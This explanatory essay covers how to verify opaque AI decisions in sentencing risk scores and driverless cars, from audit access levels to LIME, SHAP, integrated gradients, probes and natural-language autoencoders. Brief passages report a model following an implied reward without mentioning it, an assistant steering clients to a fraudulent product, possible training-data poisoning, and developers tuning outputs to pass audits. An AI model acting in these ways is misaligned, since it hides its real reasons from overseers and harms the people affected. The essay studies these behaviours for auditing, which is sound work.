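# Verifying opaque AI decisions in sentencing and driving, and explaining the results to the public

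## What makes a decision opaque, and what there is to verify

A computer model is opaque, or a black box, when the people who must rely on it cannot read the reasons for its outputs. Such models now influence some decisions that affect people's liberty and lives. Many courts in the United States use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss court, and some judges see these scores when choosing a sentence. In several American cities, taxis use an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driver.

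A judge might sentence a defendant whose file includes a score of 8 out of 10 from a commercial product such as COMPAS, and impose a longer term than the offence alone would have brought. A driverless car might approach a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, slow down, and then drive past, although the law requires it to wait. Driverless taxis have done this. The defendant and the parents of the children on the bus will both want to know why, and the two answers are hard to get for quite different reasons.

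### From an input to an output

Most risk scores come from a short formula. In an invented example, the formula starts at −2, adds 0.3 for each prior arrest, subtracts 0.05 for each year of age above 18, and converts the total z into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−z). A 28-year-old with five prior arrests gets z = −1, a probability of about 27%. With four arrests, it would be about 21%. Anyone who has the formula can work out how much the fifth arrest raised the probability. This model is interpretable, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The technique is called logistic regression, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), a study of credit scoring, also uses it as an example of a readable model.

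The car relies on deep neural networks, models that compute an output through many layers of learned numbers called weights. A camera frame enters as a grid of several million numbers. In a common design, each unit in the first layer multiplies some of those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on, until the last layer produces something the car can use, such as a probability that the object ahead is a stopped school bus. Training software sets the weights, rather than an engineer. It compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples.

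An engineer can't work out why a large network made a decision just by reading its weights afterwards. A toy network with two inputs, a and b, shows why. One unit computes a − b, another computes b − a, each turns a negative result into zero, and the output is their sum. If a is 3 and b is 1, raising a to 4 raises the output from 2 to 3. If a is 1 and b is 3, raising a to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The weight on a is +1 in one unit and −1 in the other, and a reader can't tell from either weight whether raising a will raise the output. With only two units, a reader can still see that the network computes the distance between a and b, but nobody can see what a network computes by inspecting millions of weights stacked in layers. Each weight records only how much one intermediate number counts towards another, and none is labelled with a concept such as "stop arm".

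### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell separated three things that make an algorithm opaque: secrecy, lack of technical training, and complexity.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to verifying the sentencing score. When a vendor treats its formula as a trade secret, the defendant cannot check even the arithmetic. Disclosing the formula would remove most of the problem. Car companies also keep their weights, training data and most of their logs private. Publishing the weights would let outside specialists test them, but would not make the weights understandable.

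Lack of training matters in court even after a formula is disclosed. A defendant who doesn't know what an exponential is will learn little from the formula, though an expert witness can explain it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines opacity relative to the observer, so a model may be a glass box to its developers and a black box to the people it affects.

A self-driving car's decisions are opaque because its network is so complex that even the engineers who built it, with full access and the right training, cannot follow its reasoning from pixels to path. Complexity is hardly a problem for the classic risk score, though newer AI tools are bringing it into courts as well. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* applies the term "black box" both to models whose workings are inaccessible and to models whose workings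 are known but too complex to interpret. Using one term for both can lead to the wrong remedy. A court that commissions software to explain a secret ten-line formula could learn more directly by obtaining the formula. A regulator who obtains a copy of a driving network's weights still has to work out how the network reaches its decisions.

### Verifying, explaining and justifying

Verification means checking a stated claim about a system or a decision against evidence. It does not require an explanation. A transport agency can establish that a car stopped for 500 buses out of 500 without knowing how the network recognised them. Afroogh and colleagues propose certifying deep networks through expert checks of this kind instead of after-the-fact explanations.

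An explanation tells how a decision came about. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) offers a usable standard, under which a good explanation lets an observer tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. A justification need not describe the actual process, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out.

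An accurate explanation of what caused a decision can easily fail to justify it. One of Górski's examples is an explanation in which an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal of a loan. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't settle whether a lender may hold age against anyone. A justification may also misstate the cause, as when a judge defends a long sentence by the gravity of the offence although the score was the deciding factor.

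Some philosophers conclude that we should ask for justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for procedural fairness, and for people's ability to contest decisions, than openness about the algorithm's inner workings. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) also prefer justifiability to post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the output. They criticise such explanations as rationalisation.

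But a justification can be a rationalisation, a problem courts faced long ago with human officials. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reviews the American rule for government agencies, under which a court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not supply new ones. The rule is partly meant to spare people who challenge a decision from having to answer reasons that keep changing. It does not govern sentencing judges or car makers, but its purpose also applies to defendants, who have little use for a respectable reason that played no part in the sentence. A defendant first needs a faithful explanation, one that states what actually drove the output, and then an argument about whether that was acceptable. In sentencing, the defendant needs both for the score the formula produced and for the judge's use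 of it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold towards someone or something, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing. People can trust someone who isn't trustworthy. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification and whose patients presumably trusted her. People make the opposite mistake when prejudice leads them to disbelieve someone competent. A judge who defers to an unreliable risk score makes the same mistake as Alemi's patients, and a city makes the opposite mistake if it bars a self-driving car that would have hurt fewer people than human drivers do.

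Durán and Pozzi also separate trust from reliance, the expectation that something will go on performing as it has. An owner whose car fails to start is disappointed but not betrayed. On their account, trust is reliance plus some further factor, such as goodwill or commitment, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can supply it. That dispute matters little here, because passengers and judges need grounds for reliance either way. The two main candidates are transparency about the workings and what Durán and Pozzi call computational reliabilism, in which people accept the opacity and judge reliability by indicators such as technical robustness. Both could be available for a risk score, but for now the grounds for relying on a driving network mostly have to come from such indicators.

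In the slides for *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), the statistician David Spiegelhalter takes up the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that organisations should stop aiming to increase trust and should demonstrate trustworthiness. The goal is justified confidence, which rises and falls with the evidence that a system is reliable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set the same goal for outside audits of the leading AI developers. They doubt that publication alone can achieve it, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

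### Levels of access

What an outsider can check depends on what the outsider can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels:

- Black-box access: the auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the activity of particular units.
- White-box access: the auditor sees all the weights and internal states and can retrain the model.
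- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets the surroundings of the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Event logs, the records of what a system received and did at a given moment, are hard to place in this scheme. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, treats logs as the core of grey-box access. In its running example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can correlate its logs but cannot inspect the model's internals. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with only the outputs has to infer the cause from them, so its conclusion is much less certain.

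The party with the most to lose usually has the deepest access to an AI system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes internal teams as having this access, while outside researchers and users see real-world behaviour that controlled tests can miss. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders who get access at the leading AI developers typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

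Not everyone thinks deeper access is necessary. Mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post by an auditor whose company does black-box work, replied that Casper and colleagues' paper shows what happens when academics write about a practice that goes on mostly outside academia. The auditor's position holds for claims about error rates, which can be checked using inputs, outputs and outcomes. Checking a claim that a system will never do something, or a claim about why it made a particular decision, usually requires more evidence.

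### Four claims, and the evidence for each

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as checking a specified claim against evidence, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. "The system is safe" and "the score is fair" are vague statements that could mean any of four claims.

| Claim | In sentencing | In driving | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
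| The system is accurate on average | People with high scores reoffend more often than people with low scores | The car stops for nearly all stopped school buses | Inputs, outputs and later outcomes |
| It treats groups fairly | Among people who do not reoffend, each racial group gets high scores equally often | The car detects children as reliably as adults | The same, plus group membership; training data to trace a cause |
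| It never does a certain thing | Race never enters the score | The car never passes a stopped school bus | The formula, or the weights and the surrounding software |
| This one decision had an acceptable reason | The score reflected this defendant's own record | The car passed because a police officer waved it on | Event logs, the exact model version and a means of rerunning it |

**Average accuracy** requires counting outcomes on cases like those the system will handle. For risk scores, the count is incomplete because people in prison have little chance to reoffend outside, so nobody learns whether their high scores were right. For the car, the outcome is clear immediately, but stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving, so an excellent average over all miles can hide a poor record with buses. With access to the training data, an auditor can also check that the model did not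 learn from the test cases.

**Fairness between groups** is not guaranteed even when a score is equally accurate for each group. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups receive scores, and 50 in each group go on to reoffend. In the first group, the score rates 40 of the reoffenders and 20 of the others as high risk. In the second, it rates 30 of the reoffenders and 10 of the others as high risk. The score is right about 70 people in each group, but the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were rated high risk, is 40% in the first group and 20% in the second. An auditor can find this difference using only inputs, outputs and outcomes. Finding a difference is stronger evidence than finding none, because, as Casper and colleagues warn, a system can pass simple statistical tests while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the tests can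 adjust the outputs on the test cases alone.

A single counterexample disproves a claim that a system never makes a certain mistake, but no number of successes proves it. If a car stops for 1,000 buses in a row, and the encounters are independent and typical, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence (the general rule is 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 stopped buses a month could pass 30 of them illegally. White-box access improves the search for failures because an auditor can use the weights to calculate which small changes to an image push the output towards a mistake, while a black-box tester has to guess. Reading a risk score's formula shows whether race is an input, but not whether a neutral-looking item, such as a postcode, stands in for race. Similarly, testing the car's network is not enough to verify the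 whole car, which also has sensors, maps and planning software. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a component in isolation as if it settled the risk of the whole.

**The reason for one decision** cannot be determined from any overall rate. A score that is right about 70 people in 100 may be wrong about a particular defendant, or right about him because of a clerical mistake. The natural tool is a counterfactual test, in which an investigator changes one input and checks whether the output changes. For a sentencing score, this takes a minute if the investigator has the formula and the defendant's data sheet. Testing the car's decision requires the recorded sensor data and the software version that was running that day. Mittelstadt treats having such data as a separate requirement, called traceability, because without the right data nobody can compute an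 explanation afterwards. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the internal states closest to the decision are also the first to be lost, because systems rarely save them.

A record that survives may still be false. When Brandes ran an automatic format check on made-up decision records, it caught every record with a required field missing, but accepted one whose claim, rule and limits were all blank. A correctly formatted false record passed every check he devised. Brandes also relies on Zhao and colleagues' finding that if only the audited party writes a log, an auditor cannot establish from that log that nothing was left out. This finding applies directly to car companies and score vendors.

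## The main methods for questioning a model

An investigator with the right logs and software version still needs a way to find out why the model made its decision. Some methods need only black-box access. Others use the numbers a network computes between its input and output, and a few turn those numbers into English.

A toy risk score makes it possible to compare what the methods return. Let A be 1 for a person with many prior arrests and 0 for anyone else, and let Y be 1 for a person under 25 and 0 for anyone older. The score is

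0.20 + 0.30A + 0.10Y + 0.20AY

and a court treats any score above 0.60 as high risk. The last term counts only when A and Y are both 1, so being young with many arrests adds 0.20 on top of what the two facts add separately. A person with neither gets 0.20, a person who is only young gets 0.30, and an older person with many arrests gets 0.50. The defendant in this example has both, so he scores 0.80 and is the only one of the four with a high rating. Nobody needs special software to understand a formula this short, so a reader can check every answer below by hand.

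### Counterfactual tests

The counterfactual test is the simplest method. It shows whether the outcome would have been different if a particular input had been different. If the investigator sets A to 0, the defendant's score falls to 0.30. Restoring A and setting Y to 0 gives a score of 0.50, so removing either fact ends the high rating. The test requires black-box access to the version of the model that made the decision.

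In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned this test into a way of explaining a decision to a person, by describing a change that would have led to a different one. Software can find such a change by searching for the input closest to the real one that falls on the other side of the threshold. Wachter and colleagues consider three uses for these explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future decisions. The defendant can contest his score if the arrests in his file belong to another man with the same name, by showing that the correct file would have scored 0.30. The explanation is little help to him in altering future decisions, since he can't undo an arrest and can only wait for his 25th birthday.

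Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the court counted any score above 0.25 as high risk. The defendant would still be rated high risk if only his arrests were changed (0.30) or only his age (0.50), so an investigator might conclude that neither mattered. Changing both would lower his score to 0.20, and he would no longer be rated high risk. Testing combinations of inputs solves this problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no input.

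The result also describes the formula rather than the defendant's life. An older man would have had more years to be arrested, so a file with only the age changed may not resemble any real person's. This problem is worse in driving. To learn whether the stop arm made a difference, an engineer can erase it from the recorded camera frames and rerun the software, but the edit has to look natural, and data from any other sensor that detected the arm needs a matching edit. Otherwise the test shows how the software handles a scene that would not occur on a real road.

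### Local surrogate models

With a camera frame it is also unclear which change to try first. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, tries a large number of changes at random and sums up the results in a small formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. The software divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in an image.
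2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. In an image, it greys out the patches.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, that reproduces the model's outputs as closely as possible on the copies with large weights.

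In symbols, the software chooses the formula g that minimises the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all copies z, where f is the model and π(z) is the weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They show which parts raise or lower the output near this input, and by how much.

The toy score has only four possible inputs, so the software can query all of them. Suppose it gives the defendant's own input a weight of 1, each input with one change a weight of 1/4, and the input with both changes a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting formula is then 0.072 + 0.46A + 0.26Y. It gives the defendant 0.792 instead of 0.80 because a weighted sum cannot reproduce the extra 0.20 for having both. The coefficients depend on the weights. Equal weights would give 0.40 and 0.20. As the weights of the altered inputs shrink towards zero, the coefficients approach 0.50 and 0.30, which are the drops in the two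 counterfactual tests.

LIME needs only black-box access. As Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) point out in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, the user of such a method has neither the model's parameters nor its training data and must build the explanation entirely from queries. Because LIME uses randomly altered copies of the input, two runs can explain the same decision differently. To address this, Chugh and colleagues choose the copies they expect to reduce uncertainty most and report the uncertainty that remains in each coefficient.

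Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier they had trained to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of messages it had not seen, but LIME showed that it had classified one message largely by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A court could have the same problem with a model that had learned to rely on how one county formats its files.

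The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. A model that labels any sepia-toned picture "retro" responds to the whole image, which a list of patches can't express. Fog or low sun could affect a driving network in the same way, and LIME would still return a list of patches.

### Shapley values

SHAP divides the difference between the defendant's score and a reference score among the model's inputs. The shares add up to that difference, whereas LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular total. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP by adapting a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

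The calculation starts from a reference person and adds the defendant's characteristics one at a time, recording how much the score rises each time. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the rises for each characteristic. For example, a reference person with neither the arrests nor youth scores 0.20. Adding the arrests first raises the score to 0.50, and then adding youth raises it to 0.80, so each adds 0.30. Adding youth first raises the score to 0.30, and then adding the arrests raises it to 0.80, so youth adds 0.10 and the arrests add 0.50. The averages are 0.40 for the arrests and 0.20 for youth, which add up to the total rise of 0.60.

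The general formula for the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the defendant's values and all the others have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs it is always 1/2, so the arrests get ½ × (0.50 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.40.

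A different reference person gives different shares:

| Reference person | Reference score | Share for arrests | Share for youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither young nor with many arrests | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Young only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Many arrests only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |

Youth accounts for a third of the difference in the first row and none of it in the second, yet the counterfactual test showed that the defendant would not have been rated high without it. All three results are correct, but they answer different questions. Compared with an older person with few arrests, he scores 0.40 higher because of his arrests and 0.20 higher because of his youth. Compared with other young people, his arrests explain the entire gap of 0.50, since everyone in that comparison is young. The counterfactual test shows what would have ended the high rating, and removing either his youth or his arrests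 would have done so.

A prosecutor could therefore truthfully report that the defendant's age contributed nothing to the score, while the defence could truthfully report that it made the difference between a high rating and a lower one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, draw the same lesson from a model that multiplies two inputs, and say that anyone who publishes such shares should also publish the reference.

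Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference. A student with a B+ presumably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, not with all the essays. In one of their case studies, a lending model rejected a borrower with a high income. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's income and credit score received shares of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, each received 0.02, and the debt-to-income ratio received 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest share in both comparisons, but someone who saw only the first would think that income and credit score played no part.

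The software usually averages over many reference people. If half of defendants have neither characteristic, 20% are only young, 20% only have many arrests and 10% have both, the average shares are 0.30 for the arrests and 0.16 for youth. An average can hide large individual shares because positive and negative ones cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of bicycle rentals in which the hour of the day had a tiny average share but the largest share in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

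The explanation also depends on how the software fills in the inputs that are not yet "present". Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman. In their invented population, 10% are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 50% are men who are. The average output is 0.90 and every man's is 1, so an explanation for a man who lifts well has 0.10 to divide between sex and lifting ability. If the software fills in missing inputs from the whole population, his sex gets all of it. If it uses only people who share the facts already present, sex and lifting get 0.05 each, because every good lifter in these data is a man. The sexist model then appears to base its recommendations partly on strength. Under the second rule, a defendant's race could also receive a share of a score whose formula never uses race.

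SHAP requires black-box access and a set of reference inputs. Computing exact shares requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. With more inputs, software samples the combinations. In one popular version, Lundberg and Lee keep LIME's procedure but replace its weights with ones that yield Shapley values. On the toy score, those weights force the fitted formula to match both 0.20 and 0.80 exactly, giving coefficients of 0.40 and 0.20.

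### Gradients and integrated gradients

A camera frame has millions of inputs, far too many to test by sampling combinations of pixels. With white-box access, software can more quickly compute the gradient, which measures the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels, using much the same calculation that adjusts the weights in training.

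For the toy score, the gradient is 0.30 + 0.20Y for the arrests and 0.10 + 0.20A for youth, which gives 0.50 and 0.30 for the defendant. These add up to 0.80, more than the 0.60 difference between his score and that of a person with neither, because each includes the full 0.20 for having both. (His score is also 0.80, but this is a coincidence.) The gradient shows which small changes to this exact input would move the output most.

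The gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although that input is responsible for the whole output. The court's rating behaves the same way. Around a score of 0.80, a slight change in either input leaves the rating high, so the gradient is zero for both.

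Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the way from a baseline to the actual input. The software moves all inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x, computes the gradient at each point, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Starting from a person with neither characteristic, the gradient for the arrests rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.50 and averages 0.40, while the gradient for youth rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and averages 0.20. Starting from a person who is only young, the arrests get 0.50 and youth gets 0. These results equal the Shapley shares, but the two methods can disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for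 both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers to the other is somewhat subjective.

The method calculates how much of the output each pixel accounts for, compared with a baseline. It takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network, regardless of the number of pixels. The usual baseline for images is a black picture, so the formula gives any black pixel in the photograph a share of zero. In the United States, the words "SCHOOL BUS" are painted in black, so a heat map with this baseline would give no credit to the lettering, even if the network relied on it.

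### Concept probes

A heat map can show that the pixels around the stop arm mattered without showing whether the network detected an extended stop arm or just something red. To find out, researchers look at the activations, the numbers that the units in a layer pass on for a given input. Explainability research has been moving toward this approach. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations and 18% with feature attribution, the family of methods that includes LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. But about 71% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had worked with feature attribution.

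A small network can compute the toy score. Its first unit outputs A and its second outputs Y. The third outputs A + Y − 1, or zero if that is negative, so it is active only for people with both characteristics. The network's output is 0.20 plus 0.30 times the first activation, 0.10 times the second and 0.20 times the third. For the defendant, the activations are (1, 1, 1) and the score is again 0.80.

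A concept probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. To build one for "stop arm extended", a researcher collects frames with and without an extended arm, runs the network on all of them and stores the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains a simple model, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations, and checks it on new frames. This requires grey-box access and labelled examples. The probe tests whether the network's internal state contains this information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

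The network may contain the information without using it. Suppose the toy network has a fourth unit that passes on whether the person has a job, and that the output formula gives this unit a weight of zero. A probe for employment would be right every time, although employment has no effect on anyone's score. To test whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations, which requires white-box access. Setting the fourth activation to zero leaves the defendant's score at 0.80, but setting the third to zero lowers it to 0.60, which is no longer above the threshold, so the network uses the combination of youth and arrests. A related technique, testing with concept activation vectors, combines probes with gradients by measuring how fast the output changes as the activations move in the direction the probe has found.

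A probe could help narrow down the fault in the car that passed a school bus. If the probe detects an extended stop arm in the activations recorded at that moment, the fault is more likely to be in the later stages that turn perception into a path. If it doesn't, the network may have missed the arm or stored it in a form the probe can't read.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher can build a probe only for a concept that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for recurring patterns in the activations without any labels. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of entries from a dictionary. The dictionary is usually much longer than the list, and training allows only a few entries to be active at once.

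The training works on a large collection of activations from the model under study. For each list of activations h, the autoencoder computes a strength sⱼ for every dictionary entry dⱼ, adds up the entries in those proportions, and compares the sum with h. Training adjusts the dictionary and the strengths to make the following quantity small:

‖h − Σ sⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ sⱼ

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many entries, with λ setting the balance. Afterwards a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and labels it. The label is an interpretation of the direction the autoencoder found, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that it is added later, by inspection.

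In the toy network, the three activations are (0, 0, 0) for a person with neither characteristic, (1, 0, 0) for arrests only, (0, 1, 0) for youth only and (1, 1, 1) for both. Suppose the dictionary has room for three entries, each of length 1. With one entry per unit, representing the defendant's activations takes all three entries, at a total strength of 3. If the third entry points in the direction (1, 1, 1) instead, that entry is enough by itself, at a strength of about 1.73. The penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary. An analyst would label its entries "many arrests", "young" and "young with many arrests". The "young" entry would be inactive for this young defendant, so an auditor who checked only that entry would wrongly conclude that his age played no part.

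The method requires activations from a great many inputs, so in practice an outsider needs the weights or the developer's cooperation. It shows which of the patterns the autoencoder has learned are present in a given internal state. As with probes, finding out whether a pattern affects the output requires an intervention. Much of the work concerns language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), but the same procedure can be used on the activations of a driving network. Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes a variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

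### Describing internal states in words

Labelling thousands of dictionary entries is slow, and several newer tools produce English directly. They usually start from a copy of the model under study, so that model has to be a language model. They don't work on the toy formula, and there is no ready way to apply them to a driving network that produces no text. So suppose the court has replaced its formula with a language model that reads the defendant's file and writes the same four scores.

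The logit lens is an early and simple tool. A language model's final step turns the last layer's activations into a ranking of possible next tokens, and the logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, this needs no training. But it yields only single tokens, such as "young", not a statement.

An **activation oracle** is a further-trained copy of the target model that answers questions about the target's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the method under that name in *Activation Oracles* (2025), building on earlier, narrower work. The investigator runs the target model on a text and copies its activations at chosen tokens. The investigator then gives the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary language. At each placeholder, the software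 scales one copied activation to match the size of the oracle's own activation and adds the two together. The oracle then writes its answer like any other text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind is questions about hidden instructions given to a model, such as to talk like a pirate. The second is yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it receives. As an illustration, the researchers took activations from a model trained to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever writing it, and asked the oracle for the word.

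For the defendant, an investigator could take the activations at the end of his file and ask an activation oracle, "Is this person under 25?" A "yes" would show roughly what a successful probe shows, that the activations contain this information, but the investigator would not have to train a separate probe. It would not show that age raised the score. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader of the file could. The answer would then reveal nothing about how the model had interpreted the file.

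*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented **natural-language autoencoders**, which describe a model's activations without needing a question. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and improves the reconstructor at the same time. The idea is that if the activation can be rebuilt from the description, the description must contain much of the same information.

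A description can allow someone to rebuild the internal state without being true or even in readable English, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both on summaries of the preceding text, written by another language model, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The descriptions can still contain false details, so the researchers read them for recurring themes and look for confirmation elsewhere. In one case, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that it had been representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

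Investigators can also use the reconstructor to run a counterfactual test inside the model. In an experiment with a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's internal state, and in some runs the couplet ended with "mouse". An investigator could run the same test on the court's language model by changing "young" to "middle-aged" and seeing whether the score dropped from 0.80 towards 0.50.

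Both tools require white-box access and a lot of computing. Outsiders have this access when a model's weights are public. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses an autoencoder built for an open model, Qwen3-8B, that reads one layer at one token. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a long transcript.

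### Asking the model itself

Anyone who can use a language model can ask it why it gave an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read that text as an explanation. This method requires only black-box access and is the only one here that a defendant could use without an expert. It doesn't work on formulas or ordinary driving networks, which can't answer questions.

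A language model produces its explanation one token at a time, like all its other text. The explanation may draw on the internal states that led to the decision, or it may be the sort of reason that people usually give in such cases, and the reader can't tell which from the wording. An October 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* offers some evidence for the first possibility, reporting signs that language models can introspect on their internal states. In that line of work, researchers insert the activation pattern of a concept into a model and ask what it notices, and the model can sometimes name the concept.

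The text can also leave out what mattered most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. With an ordinary prompt, it always gave an odd number. When they added a line of code implying that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Someone reading only its answers would not have known why they were wrong, but comparing the results of the two prompts, which is a counterfactual test, showed the cause.

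The same check works on the court's language model. Suppose it explains the defendant's score with "He is high risk because of his many prior arrests; his age made no difference." An investigator changes the date of birth in the file, runs the model again and gets 0.50, so his age did affect the rating. But the claim about age would be accurate if it compared him with other young people, because the Shapley share of youth is zero in that comparison. The investigator has to ask the model which comparison its explanation uses, and then test that answer too.

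## What can be proved mathematically about a network

The methods above test a single input or a sample of inputs close to it. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a network never makes a certain mistake, which such tests can't do. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that every input in the region meets the condition, or to find a counterexample, which is an input in the region that doesn't.

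### A proof by splitting

Take a network with one input x and the output

ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the step that turns a negative total into zero. The claim to prove is that the output stays below 0.3 for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. Inputs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give outputs of 0.2, 0 and 0.2. These results are consistent with the claim but don't prove it, because there are infinitely many values in between.

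The simplest way to cover every input is to track intervals. As x goes from 0.4 to 0.6, 2x − 1 goes from −0.2 to 0.2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 0.2. So does the second, because 1 − 2x covers the same range in the other direction. The sum is therefore at most 0.4, which is above 0.3, so the proof fails even though the claim holds for every input. The bound is too high because the calculation allows both units to reach 0.2 at once, but the first reaches it only at x = 0.6 and the second only at x = 0.4.

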